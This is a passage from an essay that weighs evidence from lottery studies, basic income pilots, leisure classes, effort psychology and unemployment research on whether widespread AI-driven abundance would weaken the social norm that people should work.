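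To compare prizes of different sizes, economists work out how much a prize would add to someone's income each year if they spread it over the rest of their life. For each extra dollar a year, American households earned about 50 cents less, paid 10 cents less tax on their earnings, and spent 60 cents more. The main Swedish estimate was only 14 cents of lost earnings per dollar. Much of the gap comes from what the researchers counted, as the American team showed by recalculating both figures in the same ways:

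| Fall in yearly earnings for each extra dollar a year | United States | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Whole household, before tax | 52 cents | 33 cents |
| Winner only, before tax | 43 cents | 27 cents |
| Winner only, before tax, assuming a lower interest rate | 49 cents | 28 cents |
| Winner only, after tax | 41 cents | 14 cents |

Tax makes the biggest difference. Sweden taxes higher earnings heavily, so a Swede who gives up some pay loses much less in take-home income. The interest rate also matters. At a lower rate a prize yields less each year, so the same fall in earnings is larger relative to the yearly income from the prize.

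On the same measure, the Swedish response is still about 40% smaller than the American one, and a Dutch study found a response close to Sweden's. One might expect the reverse if Americans were unusually attached to work. The difference may be because Europeans already had more time off and so had less reason to take more. Golosov and colleagues warn against using estimates from one country to predict behaviour in another.

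The American figure of 52 cents per dollar happens to be close to the 50 cents implied by the simple rule for the value of time used earlier. In that example, $320 a day in dividends was just enough to make a woman give up $160 a day in wages. The average winner in the American study earned about $34,500 a year before the prize. At 52 cents per dollar, someone with those earnings would stop working once they had about $66,000 a year from other sources.

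Very few winners had anything like that. Half of the American prizes were worth less than about $1,900 a year after tax, and the average was about $8,100. Even the million-kronor prize in Sweden was about six times a typical Swede's annual disposable income. Most people in both studies still needed a job, so the studies show how people respond to being somewhat richer.

The American estimate may also not hold for much larger sums. Winners of less than $300,000 cut their yearly earnings by more than $5.50 for every $100 they won, but winners of more than $1 million cut theirs by less than $1. This is partly because nobody can cut their earnings below zero. But the older studies found that most people who won millions kept their jobs, so some must have had reasons to work other than pay.

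The two kinds of evidence agree quite well on how many people quit. American lottery winners were 3.7 percentage points less likely to have a job for every $100,000 they won, or 6.7 points at the average prize of about $181,000. About 80% of winners had jobs beforehand, so roughly one worker in twelve stopped working because of the prize.

Among the poorest quarter of winners, the chance of having a job fell by 5.2 percentage points per $100,000, compared with 2.3 among the richest quarter. The richest quarter still gave up more pay in total, because more of them kept working but earned less. An extra $10,000 a year also made winners who stayed employed about 10% more likely to move to a lower-paying firm, and the researchers suggest that they were accepting less pay for better conditions.

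These figures can't show whether winners kept working because they liked it or because others expected it. A lottery winner is keener to quit, but nearly everyone around them still works, so in the earlier model they would face almost the maximum disapproval for quitting. If everyone became rich at once, that disapproval could weaken, and many more people might stop working than the lottery studies suggest.

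A lottery winner's job also pays the same after the win as before. In Bostrom's scenario, wages would fall as machines got cheaper, giving people another reason to stop working. The lottery studies are therefore better evidence that money alone doesn't make people quit than that people would keep working under abundance.

### Basic income trials

A basic income gives people money every month instead of all at once, which is closer to how governments might share the gains from AI. American organisations and local governments ran at least 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025 (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026, *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*). The pilots paid a total of $481 million to more than 40,000 people, or about $12,000 each, which is too little to retire on.

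OpenResearch, a non-profit research group, ran one of the most generous trials. It gave 1,000 low-income people in two American states $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024, *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*). Another 2,000 people received $50 a month for comparison. The larger payment raised recipients' incomes by about 40%. CBS News reported that they worked 1.3 to 1.4 fewer hours a week than the comparison group and used the time for leisure.

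In a later version of the paper, Vivalt and colleagues estimate that recipients' income from other sources fell by about $2,000 a year. That is about 17 cents for each dollar they received, far less than the 52 cents among lottery winners. But the payments were due to stop after three years, and anyone who had quit would then have needed another job. It may be fairer to compare the whole $36,000 with a lottery prize of the same size, which would also reduce earnings by about $2,000 a year, at $5.50 for every $100 won.

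Younger people accounted for much of the effect. Recipients under 30 were about four percentage points less likely to have a job than their peers in the comparison group, but OpenResearch's *Key Findings* show no clear effect on employment or hours among those over 30. Younger people might feel less obliged to work, but they might equally have fewer bills to pay or find it easier to get another job later. The researchers regard the age comparison as exploratory.

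Recipients did not spend enough of their extra free time on other productive activities to make up for the lost work. They reported greater wellbeing than the comparison group in the first year, but the difference then disappeared. This is a little discouraging for the idea that people will flourish once they have more money and time, although recipients gained only an hour or so a week, which is hardly enough to change someone's life.

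Germany's Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen ("basic income pilot project") found no fall in working hours. The association Mein Grundeinkommen and the German Institute for Economic Research gave just over 120 people €1,200 a month for three years from 2021. The recipients, who were between 21 and 40, lived alone and had middling incomes, worked about 40 hours a week on average, much like a comparison group of nearly 1,600 people. With so few recipients, the researchers could easily have missed an effect as small as the American one.

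The German recipients also reported greater satisfaction with their working lives, but that is an attitude to their own jobs, not to people without jobs. The American results on jobs, hours and income cannot show whether recipients' views of people without jobs changed either.

Chan and colleagues left basic income trials out of their review because most participants still worked and needed to. That decision seems right. A trial that paid everyone in a town enough to live on for life would be very expensive, but it would come closer to Bostrom's scenario because people could see their neighbours stop working and adjust their expectations.

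### Classes that looked down on work

A duke at the court of Louis XIV would probably have been insulted if someone had asked what he did for a living. French nobles who went into ordinary trade could lose their noble status. A whole class can therefore hold a norm against paid work and punish those who break it.

In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), the American economist Thorstein Veblen explained such norms as a way to display wealth. Rich people could not win esteem for their money unless others knew about it, and a life without useful work was good evidence because poor people could not afford one. Veblen called this *conspicuous leisure*. Idleness leaves nothing to show for it, so people spent years learning things that earned them nothing, such as elaborate manners and dead languages. Veblen tells of a French king who let a fire burn him to death because the servant whose job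 was to move his chair was away.

On this explanation, idleness confers status only while most people cannot afford it. If machines gave everyone a good income, being without a job would no longer be a sign of high rank. The leisure class could not expand to include everybody and keep its contempt for work, because that contempt would no longer set its members apart. People might then stop caring whether others worked, or they might find something else to look down on.

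The second possibility worries Collier, whose 2026 essay in the magazine *Asterisk* argues that people would be left with relationships if AI did all the other work. Collier thinks that people do not need work to live meaningful lives, but they do need the respect of their peers. A job lets them earn it through what they do. Without jobs, respect would depend more on whom they know and which group they belong to.

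Collier's main example is court life at Versailles, where rich people got richer mostly through their connections. The duc de Saint-Simon, who wrote the best-known memoirs of that court, spent much of his life in disputes over rank, including one about whether magistrates could wear a certain ceremonial hat in the presence of dukes. Courtiers went to the theatre to see who else was there. According to the historian Antoine Lilti, even at the famous salons, where people supposedly discussed philosophy, they mostly exchanged political gossip. Collier found much the same preoccupations in the memoirs of Catherine the Great, who was far more open-minded than Saint-Simon but lived at a similar court.

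These examples fit Keynes's gloomy view of the idle rich. They are weaker evidence about a society with a universal income, because courtiers could profit from intrigue. The king handed out land and lucrative posts, and a noble who lost his favour could lose a good deal of money, so intrigue was in a sense the courtiers' job. People who received a fixed income by right would not need to flatter anybody to get it.

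Collier's own discussion of friendship supports the same conclusion. Adam Smith and other Scottish Enlightenment thinkers believed that people could be better friends once they earned their own living, because they no longer depended on relatives and patrons. A universal income could give people that same independence. Collier replies that they would still depend on their relationships for identity and belonging, even with their material needs met. This seems too pessimistic, since jobs are not the only impersonal way to earn respect. A chess player gets a high rating by winning games, whoever their parents are, and runners, gardeners and amateur musicians can also earn respect for what they do. It is much less certain that most people could earn enough respect this way to replace what they get from a job.

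Collier's more recent example is *Women of the Upper Class*, Susan Ostrander's 1984 study of rich women in a Midwestern American city. Their husbands had jobs, but only one of the women did, and none felt obliged to get one. They spent much of their time on the boards of hospitals, orchestras and charities, raising money. About a third disliked this work but did it because their circle expected it. Few cared much whether it achieved anything, and one admitted that her satisfaction came from the "illusion of being useful".

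These women no longer felt obliged to have a job, but they all felt they had to justify their position by giving something back, perhaps because they lived in a society where most people worked. Alexis de Tocqueville similarly wrote in the nineteenth century that a rich American felt public opinion required him to devote his leisure to business or public duties, and would have had a bad reputation if he had merely lived for pleasure. Wealth alone had not freed these people from the norm, because they still cared what working people thought of them, whereas French courtiers cared mainly about the opinion of other courtiers.

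The expectation to work has since grown stronger among the rich. Collier notes that the very rich today mostly have jobs or spend their time with people who do, and suggests that the 1980s may have been the last decade in which wealthy women could ignore this expectation. If so, attitudes among the people who least need to work have moved in the opposite direction to the one Bostrom's premise predicts. But women gained access to much better jobs over the same period, so the change may have more to do with opportunity than with wealth.

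Collier's history also raises a problem for Bostrom's idea that people praise work because they could not avoid it. Collier argues that before industrialisation there was very little sense that work could be dignified or meaningful in itself. Yet most people then had no choice about working, so on Bostrom's explanation peasants should have praised work more than anyone.

A twentieth-century example comes from Boston's West End, a poor Italian-American neighbourhood where the sociologist Herbert Gans lived in 1957 and 1958. The men mostly had insecure manual jobs. They needed the money, but thought little about their work and never boasted about it. They cared much more about their standing among the relatives and old friends they spent their evenings with. People who conformed were well regarded, and a boy who did too well at school or wanted an office job could expect to be bullied.

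Work was not very central to the West Enders' lives, even though they needed their wages. Gans thought their outlook was mostly a sensible response to chronic poverty and was already changing as better jobs became available. His account fits Bostrom's premise that values follow conditions, but in this case people cared more about work as they got richer. Necessity may be enough to make people work, but for them to praise work, they may also need jobs that reward effort. If so, automation could weaken the work norm by eliminating careers, whether or not people became rich.

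### Public jobs in the Gulf

Oil gave the Gulf states large incomes that did not depend on most of their citizens' labour, and their governments shared much of the money by giving citizens jobs. In 2001 most of these states employed more than 60% of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed 90%. Foreigners did most of the work in private firms.

Public employees in Arab countries report being happier and more satisfied with life than private employees, which researchers attribute to secure jobs, higher pay and lighter workloads. Young people in the Gulf have often preferred to wait unemployed for a government job rather than take a private one. Their families must at least have tolerated this, so the expectation that young adults should take whatever work is available seems to have been fairly weak. But even people who disapprove of idleness might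 wait for a job that pays more for less work.

The decision to hand out jobs instead of cheques is also hard to interpret. Citizens and rulers may still have believed that an adult should have a job even when the country didn't need the work, which would be evidence that a work norm survived great wealth. Rulers may also have found jobs useful for rewarding loyalty, since they could choose whom to hire and promote. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to ask Gulf citizens what they think of somebody who lives comfortably without a job. Collier has heard that men in the Gulf may be an exception to the rule that rich people today work, but was still looking for good ethnographic studies of them.

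The arrangement came under strain after oil prices crashed in 2014. Governments tried to move citizens into private jobs, but those used to government pay were reluctant to accept less. When the public objected to subsidy cuts, the authorities often responded with repression. Chan and colleagues take this as a warning about relying on a state for one's livelihood. The episode also suggests that expectations formed in years of plenty can persist after conditions change, and a work norm might persist after scarcity ends in the same way.

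### Monks, athletes and bohemians

Bostrom gives more favourable examples of life without work than the court of Versailles. Hammerton praises the historical case studies in *Deep Utopia* as precedents for a leisure culture. In its review of the book, The Economist names aristocrats, bohemians, monastics, athletes and the retired as groups whose lives suggest how people might spend their time.

Monastic communities have lasted for centuries without paying their members wages or letting them own property, and monks still have full days. But they are expected to work. The Rule of Saint Benedict, which has governed many Western monasteries since the sixth century, calls idleness the enemy of the soul and sets hours for manual labour. Athletes also follow strict routines, and they admire effort at least as much as office workers do. Both groups are good evidence that people can organise their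 lives around something other than a career, but they give little reason to think that people would stop judging one another by how hard they try.

Bohemians come closer to the change in attitudes that Bostrom's argument depends on. The artists and writers of nineteenth-century Paris who gave the word its modern meaning often despised regular employment and the respectable people who had it, and many were poor. Like the West Enders, they show that a group can reject the usual view of work without being rich, as long as its members care more about each other's opinions than outsiders'.

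All these groups depended on other people's labour. The peasants who fed the nobles had good reason to call them freeloaders, but little power to make them work. Machines would remove that grievance, so a leisured society could be easier to justify than any leisured class has been. But most monks, athletes and bohemians wanted the life they led, and those who disliked it could often go back to an ordinary job. A whole society would not be self-selected in this way, and if machines did nearly all the work, people who missed having a job would have none to go back to. Their position would be closer to that of the retirees who felt forced out.

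## Why effort is admired even when it produces nothing

The athletes and monks in Bostrom's examples have no ordinary careers, but they respect people who push themselves. In everyday life, too, people judge effort separately from employment. Few people would call a retired accountant lazy if she gets up at five to train for a marathon, or admire a manager who sleeps through the afternoon on full pay. If abundance changed only what people think about jobs, they might stop expecting one another to have one but still look down on anyone who took life easy.

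The *moralization of effort* is the tendency to judge hard-working people as morally better, even when their effort produces nothing extra. This complicates Bostrom's argument. If machines produced everything, they could remove the complaint about living off other people's labour, but people who already admire unproductive effort would have no obvious reason to stop.

### Equal output, unequal effort

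*The Moralization of Effort* (Celniker, Gregory and colleagues, 2023) reports eight studies with 5,502 people. In the basic comparison, two workers produced the same output, but one had to try much harder. Participants judged the harder worker to be the more moral person, rewarded the extra effort with money, and were keener to have that worker as a partner. An employer would have no economic reason to share this preference, and might well prefer the other worker, who could presumably produce more.

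The effect appeared when people judged personal fitness and charitable fundraising as well as jobs. Fitness is the more relevant case for a world without work, because someone who exercises hard produces nothing that anyone else can use.

The results were similar in South Korea and France. The French work about a third fewer hours a year than they did in 1929, so a country can evidently cut its working hours substantially and still admire effort. In *Is it Worth the Hustle?*, Roth repeated one of the studies in Germany and Mexico and found the effect there too.

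However, these are judgements of strangers in very short stories. A reader who knows only that two people did the same work, and that one of them found it hard, has little except effort to judge them by. *See me, judge me, pay me* points out that the early experiments also described only men, mostly at work, and neglected settings such as unpaid care for elderly people.

### What effort tells other people

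Celniker and colleagues think people use effort to decide whom to cooperate with. Output is a poor guide to how a partner will behave because it depends on talent, luck and equipment as well as willingness to work. Someone who keeps going at a task they find hard shows they will put up with discomfort to finish it, and they may do the same when a partner needs them.

Some invented numbers show how the inference works. Suppose half of all people are reliable partners. Reliable people work hard at a dull task 80% of the time, and unreliable people do so 40% of the time. If an observer sees someone working hard, the chance that this person is reliable is

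(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67

For somebody who takes it easy, the chance is only 25%. The calculation does not include what the person produces, so an observer can sensibly care about effort even when output is equal.

Abundance would make choosing a lazy partner less harmful. A farmer who does so may go hungry, whereas someone with a share of the machines' output would lose only some company or a good game of tennis. Effort might also become less informative. If only 44% of reliable people worked hard, because the rest saw no point in doing what a machine could do, seeing someone work hard would raise the chance that they are reliable from 50% to just 52%.

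But people would still need to know whom they could rely on. They would marry, raise children and play in bands, and a husband who gives up whenever things get difficult is a problem at any income. If the explanation is right, people would keep watching for effort, but in whatever activities still showed what someone was like. That would fit Bostrom's argument fairly well, because a job would no longer be an especially important test of character.

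It also assumes that people's reactions would change when the facts did. Someone who learned as a child to admire hard work may keep admiring it without asking whether it still reveals anything.

### Judging lottery winners who keep working

Most lottery winners keep their jobs, and other people seem to think better of them for it. In experiments that Eric Uhlmann and colleagues published in 2009, participants read about a postal worker who won millions and either retired or stayed on. Americans, but not Mexicans, had special praise for a young winner who stayed. In another story, two potato peelers shared a winning ticket, and one retired young while the other kept working. Americans preferred the one who stayed when the researchers asked for their gut feeling, but not when they asked for a rational judgement.

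Uhlmann's team attributed this to the Puritans who settled New England and saw success through hard work as a sign of God's favour. According to their theory, *Implicit Puritanism*, Americans of any religion or none absorb this attitude from their culture.

Tierney, Hardy and colleagues (2021), in *A creative destruction approach to replication*, tested the theory against several rivals, with Uhlmann as one of the researchers. About 6,100 people in four countries read about Sarah, a postal worker who wins the lottery at either 23 or 46. They rated her moral character from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good). The ratings below are averages across the two ages:

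| Raters | Sarah keeps working | Sarah retires | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 5.85 | 4.99 | 0.86 |
| United States (online workers) | 5.71 | 4.99 | 0.72 |
| United States (survey panel) | 5.91 | 5.18 | 0.73 |
| Australia | 5.66 | 4.73 | 0.93 |
| Britain | 5.59 | 4.82 | 0.77 |

People outside the United States clearly share the preference, and the gap was if anything a little smaller among Americans. Overall the effect was about 0.65 standard deviations. If you picked one person who read that Sarah stayed and another who read that she retired, the first would give her the higher rating roughly two times in three. Tierney and colleagues had asked 221 researchers to forecast the results, and on average they expected an effect half as large.

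Being Protestant, being religious or living in New England made no consistent difference to raters' judgments. The special praise for a young worker did not reappear either. Instead, people judged Sarah a little more harshly for retiring at 23 than at 46, perhaps because 46 is closer to the age when they find it acceptable to stop working.

In the potato-peeler story, Americans, Britons and Australians again favoured the man who kept working more strongly when they went with their gut, while Indians favoured him about equally either way. Unlike in the original study, people in all four countries still favoured him when they tried to be rational. Tierney and colleagues suggest that the gap between gut feeling and considered opinion may be larger in richer societies, but the sample included only one poor country, so this is little more than a guess. If it is true, growing wealth might change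 what people say about work on reflection well before it changes how they react to a neighbour who gives it up.

Sarah lives on her own winnings, so the usual complaint about freeloaders hardly applies to her. She doesn't need the money, but if she stays in her job, people still get their letters, so raters may have been praising her for being useful. The studies by Celniker and colleagues deal with this better because they hold output equal.

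Sarah also scored above the midpoint of 4 in every group when she retired. Raters thought an idle millionaire was a fairly good person, but not as good as one who kept delivering the post. They seem to have withheld some praise from her more than they felt contempt for her.

Another of the experiments suggests that once people think somebody is idle, they may start to imagine other faults as well. People read about Julia, who either worked long hours or was unemployed and not looking for a job. In both versions she went to a party and stayed overnight. A memory test later included the false statement that she had slept with the host. There were four stories of this kind, two of which instead described someone's sex life and tested what people remembered about their work. Across the four, participants tended to misremember lazy people as promiscuous and promiscuous people as lazy. This happened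 in all four countries, though less in India.

How much people blame idleness may depend on what effort would have earned. *How do Chinese people evaluate “Tang-Ping” (lying flat) and effort-making* examined attitudes to *tang ping*, or "lying flat", the Chinese term for refusing to strive at work. People praised effort whether or not it was likely to pay off. They disapproved of lying flat in general, but rated it neutrally when hard work would bring little return. If wages became very low, people could therefore still admire effort but no longer disapprove of idleness. However, the low returns in the study came from unfair treatment, and people may feel less sympathy for someone whose work is worthless only because a machine does it cheaply.

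### The effort paradox

People who admire effort in others often avoid it themselves. In a 2018 paper, the psychologists Michael Inzlicht, Amitai Shenhav and Christopher Olivola described what they called the *effort paradox*. Given two ways to get the same reward, people generally choose the easier one. Yet they can value a result more because it was hard to get, and sometimes they choose an activity because it is hard.

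The best-known example is what Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely called the "IKEA effect". People who had assembled a plain storage box bid 63% more for it than people who saw the same box already assembled. The effect disappeared when builders failed to finish, so they seem to have valued successful effort, not just effort.

At work, the alternative to effort is usually an easier way of doing the same job, but in a post-work society it may be doing nothing at all. Wu, Ferguson and Inzlicht found in 2023 that people showed little tendency to avoid mental effort, such as doing sums, when the other choice was to do nothing. A 2025 paper on the reading list for *Doing It the Hard Way*, a Hidden Brain podcast episode with Inzlicht, gives experimental evidence that exerting effort increases meaning. People might therefore keep seeking out difficult things to do even if nobody was watching.

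How hard people try also depends on what others do. In 12 studies with 1,957 people, Emily Zohar and Inzlicht found that people tried harder when others did, but did not ease off to match those who took it easy (abstract reprinted in Lewis, 2026, *Inside the Mind*). The Swedish research on sick leave found instead that relaxed habits spread more easily than strict ones. The Swedish evidence is probably the better guide to jobs, because an extra week off work is quite attractive, while little is at stake in a choice between tasks in an experiment. The experiments may be more relevant to games and hobbies, where a few keen people could raise everyone's standards.

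### When a tool removes the effort

AI already lets people produce the same work with less effort, and some of them are thought less of for using it. Reif, Larrick and Soll studied this in four experiments in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (2025). In *People who use AI may pay a social price* (2025), Dolan reports that 497 people in the first experiment imagined using either an AI tool or an ordinary one at work. Those who imagined using AI expected colleagues to think them lazier and easier to replace, and were less willing to admit using it.

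Their fears were justified. In the second experiment, 1,215 people read about employees who had help from AI, help from another source such as a colleague, or no help. They rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than the other employees, whatever the employee's age, gender or occupation. The AI users cannot have been rated lower only because they saved effort, since employees helped by a colleague save effort too.

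In the third experiment, 1,718 people acted as managers and chose between candidates who used AI every day and candidates who never did. The managers' pay depended on how well the candidate performed. Managers who did not use AI tended to pick non-users, while those who used it often were more likely to pick users.

In the last experiment, the penalty depended on the job. People with little experience of AI thought AI users were lazy and less suited to manual work, such as writing notes by hand. The penalty disappeared when the job was to send personalised emails, for which AI was clearly useful, and AI users seemed slightly better suited to it.

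The raters seem to have treated AI use as a clue to what someone was like, and to have ignored it when there was a good reason to use the tool. This fits the idea that effort is a signal. If they simply admired effort for its own sake, they should also have marked down the AI user who wrote emails. But they were judging who would do a job well, and might have been less forgiving if asked who was the better person.

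In another study, published in *Research*, Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025) had reviewers assess identical computer code. Reviewers rated the engineer's competence 9% lower if they believed AI had helped, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Part of this is reasonable, since code written with AI's help is weaker evidence of an engineer's skill, but the difference by sex and age is harder to defend.

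The penalty for using AI will probably shrink as more people use it. *Inspired or entitled?* argues that AI use becomes a weaker cue as the tools become standard practice. Spreadsheets are already standard in accounting, and people don't think accountants are lazy for using them.

Admiration for effort may last longer where effort shows affection. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes research by Scott Claessens, Pierce Veitch and Jim Everett, who found that people criticised the use of AI for social tasks much more than its use for writing code or organising schedules. Everett said that using AI makes others think "you care less about the task and what it represents". In the Clearer Thinking interview, Greenberg gave Bostrom the similar example of a wedding speech written by an AI system. The speech might be very good, he said,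 but whoever had asked the speaker to give it could still be disappointed that the speaker had put no thought into it.

### Artificial purpose

Bostrom proposes *artificial purpose* for a world in which machines can do everything. People would adopt goals that, like a golfer's, rule out the easy ways of reaching them, so effort would again be necessary by definition.

Mountaineers already rule out easier ways to reach their goal. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that a climber could hire a helicopter to the top of Everest, but everyone knows that this would be cheating. People admire the climb even though it produces nothing anybody needs. The moralization of effort supports Bostrom's argument on this point, because if people respected only useful effort, those who spent their lives on artificial goals would get little respect.

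Some people may find such goals too arbitrary to live by. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that other people can supply more real purposes. If Anna cares about Ben's wishes, and Ben wants her to do something herself, she has a reason to do it, and no robot can do it for her. He admitted this bare version was "a bit hokey". Alexander also finds it gimmicky, and imagines someone pledging to be sad unless a friend climbs Everest. He thinks competing in a sporting event that one's community cares about, such as the World Cup, would be a more natural example.

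Alexander doubts that sport would survive. A weightlifter's success depends on biology and training, and the sport is exciting partly because nobody fully understands either. If a computer could use a lifter's genes and training plan to predict without error how much they would lift in two years, a few people with the best genes would compete to follow the perfect plan most exactly. A lifter who missed one session for their mother's funeral would lose the gold medal to a rival who missed none.

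Predicting results seems a bigger problem for spectators than for athletes. Most people who run a marathon know that they won't win and have a good idea of their time, but they run anyway. A perfect forecast might make effort easier to admire, because it would separate effort from talent. If the computer could predict that one woman could lift at most 80 kilos and another 150, anyone could see that the first had done better by lifting 79 than the second by lifting 120. But as the funeral example shows, a contest that measured only dedication would reward people for neglecting everything else.

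Many games would also stay uncertain. Alexander allows that forecasts for team sports might still be probabilities, such as a 78.6% chance that the Boston Red Sox win a baseball game. Chess ratings already predict results well. By the standard formula, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% of the available points. But players with equal ratings have equal chances, so clubs can keep games exciting by matching people of similar strength.

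Alexander's objection about enhanced bodies is harder to answer. If athletes had engineered genes or robot bodies, the richest could buy the best ones, and sport would depend on arguments over which advantages were fair. Sports officials could set limits, as they do with drugs and equipment, but Alexander thinks it would be hard even to define an unfair advantage. This problem applies more to Bostrom's distant future than to a society that has only lost its jobs.

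Alexander was more enthusiastic about an idea that Bostrom mentions only in passing, zones that people keep free of advanced technology. A climber who fell there would die, which would make the effort serious. It would also raise the question of whether rescuers should come for a climber who lay in a crevasse and had changed their mind.

### Games, care and craft

The experiments on fitness and fundraising suggest that admiration for effort could shift from jobs to other activities. Someone who trained hard, looked after a sick friend or spent years learning to make violins could earn respect much as a hard worker does now. But the experiments do not show that everybody without a job would benefit, and people who did none of these things might get no more respect than an idle person does today.

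Observers can now treat unemployment as a rough sign that a person doesn't try, though this is often unfair. If almost nobody had a job, they would have to look at what people do instead. Raters who read the story about Sarah learned that she retired but not how she spent her days, so some may have assumed she was idle. A better experiment would compare a winner who quits to care for her father, one who quits to train for a marathon and one who quits to watch television. If the carer and the runner were rated as highly as the woman who kept her job, people would be objecting to idleness rather than to the lack of a job. If all three were rated equally badly, the work norm would be harder to change than Bostrom's argument allows.

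Games, care and craft would probably attract different amounts of admiration. Effort in games is easy to see because strangers can compare scores. Much of the effort of care happens at home, where only the family sees it. But if the Kent research is a guide, the person receiving care may value the effort as proof of affection, even when a machine could do the task better. Craft falls somewhere in between. Buyers already pay extra for a print that a person made, but a violin maker still needs someone who wants a handmade violin.

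Admiration for effort is a problem for Bostrom's leisure culture, which is supposed to value enjoyment and appreciation over usefulness. Artificial goals fit what people already admire because they demand effort, but a person who was perfectly happy drinking tea, reading novels and watching the sea might still seem to her neighbours to be wasting her life. Schools could reduce this problem by teaching kinds of appreciation that take work, such as following a string quartet. Children who learned this would enjoy their leisure more, but they might also grow up to look down on people who preferred pleasures that take less effort.

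## What happens when only some people stop working

Suppose AI systems take over most legal drafting while hospitals still need nurses. A paralegal who loses her job may have a husband, parents and friends who still work. They expect her to look for another job, and she probably expects it of herself. Even if the state replaces her full income, she is still the only adult in her family who isn't working.

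Bostrom's argument describes a world in which hardly anyone has a job. The objection from unevenness is that AI probably won't remove all jobs at once, and may never remove those that customers want a person to do. In the meantime, people who still have jobs would sustain the work norm, and people without jobs would suffer from it. Someone who raises this objection can accept that abundance would eventually end the norm, but worry that millions of people might first spend years failing to live up to it.

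How serious the problem is depends on why losing a job hurts. If most of the harm comes from lost pay, a generous universal income would repair it, whatever other people thought of those without jobs. But money would not be enough if much of the harm comes from the norm that people should work.

### What people lose with a job

The social psychologist Marie Jahoda called pay the *manifest* benefit of a job, meaning the reason people take it. She thought a job also brings five unintended, or *latent*, benefits: a structure for the day, contact with other people, status and identity, regular activity, and a shared purpose. In her view, unemployed people suffer mainly because they lose these latent benefits.

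David Fryer, another psychologist, thought unemployed people suffer mainly because they lose their pay. People who are short of money can't plan ahead or do much about their situation, and he argued that this helplessness causes most of their distress.

Creed and Macintyre (2001), in *The relative effects of deprivation of the latent and manifest benefits*, compared the two theories using questionnaires from 248 unemployed people in Australia. Financial strain explained more of the differences in wellbeing than anything else, as Fryer would expect. The latent benefits also mattered. Status was the most important, followed by time structure and shared purpose. According to the abstract, all five latent benefits contributed to wellbeing, but Chan and colleagues report that social contact and regular activity did not predict it in this study. Because Creed and Macintyre questioned people only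 once, their results can't show whether money worries made people unhappy or unhappy people worried more about money.

Status is the hardest of the latent benefits to replace while others are still working. A woman without a job can give her week some structure by joining a choir, but she can't decide how much other people respect her.

Unemployed people's moods also suggest that something besides daily hardship makes them dissatisfied with their lives. Andreas Knabe and colleagues found in 2010 that long-term unemployed people feel sadder than employed people during similar activities but spend more of the day on things they enjoy, so the two groups feel about equally good over a whole day. Yet the unemployed are much less satisfied with their lives, perhaps because they compare their lives with what they think a life should be. In *A Note on Unhappiness and Unemployment Duration*, the economist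 Andrew Clark (2006) found little sign in three large European surveys from the 1990s that people get used to being unemployed.

### Retiring from unemployment

The best evidence that the norm itself does harm comes from people who stopped being unemployed without getting a job. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011), in *Changing Identity*, followed 696 Germans who had been out of work for at least two years when they retired. Retirement changed little except that they were now called retired instead of unemployed. They had no job before or after, and their average income rose by only about 6%.

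Their life satisfaction rose from 6.12 to 6.47 on a scale from 0 to 10 and stayed near that level in the following years. Among about 2,100 people who retired from a job, life satisfaction stayed at about 7.2. The change of label from unemployed to retired therefore closed roughly a third of the gap between the two groups. Much of the remaining gap probably has other causes, since the unemployed were also poorer, less healthy and less educated.

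Hetschko and colleagues attribute the rise to a change in the standards people apply to themselves. People of working age are expected to have a job and pensioners are not, so an unemployed man who retires no longer falls short of what is expected of him.

He may also just be glad to stop applying for jobs. However, the researchers adjusted for whether people had recently looked for work, and for most of the period German rules let unemployed people over 58 draw benefits without having to accept job offers. People may also have retired when they expected to enjoy it, but many had to retire as soon as they qualified for a pension. In a later summary of the work, Hetschko and colleagues report that the gain was even larger among those who had to retire. Relief about money is harder to rule out, because a pension is more secure than unemployment benefit even when the two pay the same.

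A wider European study that Chan and colleagues review similarly found that depression fell by 23% once people passed their country's early retirement age. State payments and social activities did not increase significantly.

These results are encouraging for Bostrom in one respect, because they suggest that people can feel better about not working as soon as nobody expects them to work. But retired people are excused from working partly because everyone who lives long enough is excused too. A government could declare people who lost their jobs to AI retired, but their neighbours might not accept this while others of the same age were still working.

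### A Swiss vote on the unemployed

If the work norm does harm, unemployed people should be worse off where it is stronger. Researchers usually guess at a norm's strength from how people behave, but *The Role of Social Work Norms in Job Searching and Subjective Well-Being* (Stutzer and Lalive, 2003) uses a Swiss referendum to measure what people believed.

In September 1997, Swiss voters decided whether to keep a cut in unemployment benefits. The cut was only 3% for people who had earned more and 1% for those who had earned less, so voters had little money at stake. Much of the public argument was about whether the unemployed wanted to work. One senior official had said that at least two-thirds of them were addicts, alcoholics or "work shy". The cut lost narrowly, with 49.2% in favour, and support varied greatly even between neighbouring communities.

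Stutzer and Lalive took a community's vote for the cut as a sign of a strong work norm. In cantons where support for the cut was higher, more people in an earlier survey had not rejected the statement that someone who doesn't live off their own income is useless (a correlation of 0.55).

The researchers then followed 76,770 people who lost their jobs in the six months after the vote, across 2,550 communities. They compared communities within the same local job market, so that a shortage of jobs in one part of the country would not distort the results. Where support for the cut was about 11 percentage points higher, people found work about 11 days sooner, when a typical spell of unemployment lasted 140 days. Reducing benefits from 80% to 70% of a person's old wage had a similar effect.

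Unemployed people were less happy in those places, though they should have been at least as happy there if neighbours had simply been more helpful and passed on news of jobs. In survey data on 1,397 people from 125 communities, unemployed people were about 35 percentage points less likely than employed people to rate their satisfaction at 9 or 10 out of 10. Where support for the cut was one standard deviation higher, their chance of giving such a rating was about 20 points lower still. One unemployed woman said in an interview that she had lost many friends, who told people like her, "If one wants to work, one will find work."

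The pressure seems to have worked through conversation. A ten-percentage-point increase in support for the cut raised the job-finding rate by 10.8% among native speakers of the local language, but by only 2.2% among people who spoke it as a second language. The effect was also weaker in larger towns, where it is easier to avoid people.

Stutzer and Lalive acknowledge that causation could partly run the other way: long experience of unemployment could make a community more tolerant. The vote also measured disapproval of living on taxes from other people's wages, and that disapproval might not extend to living on a share of what machines produce.

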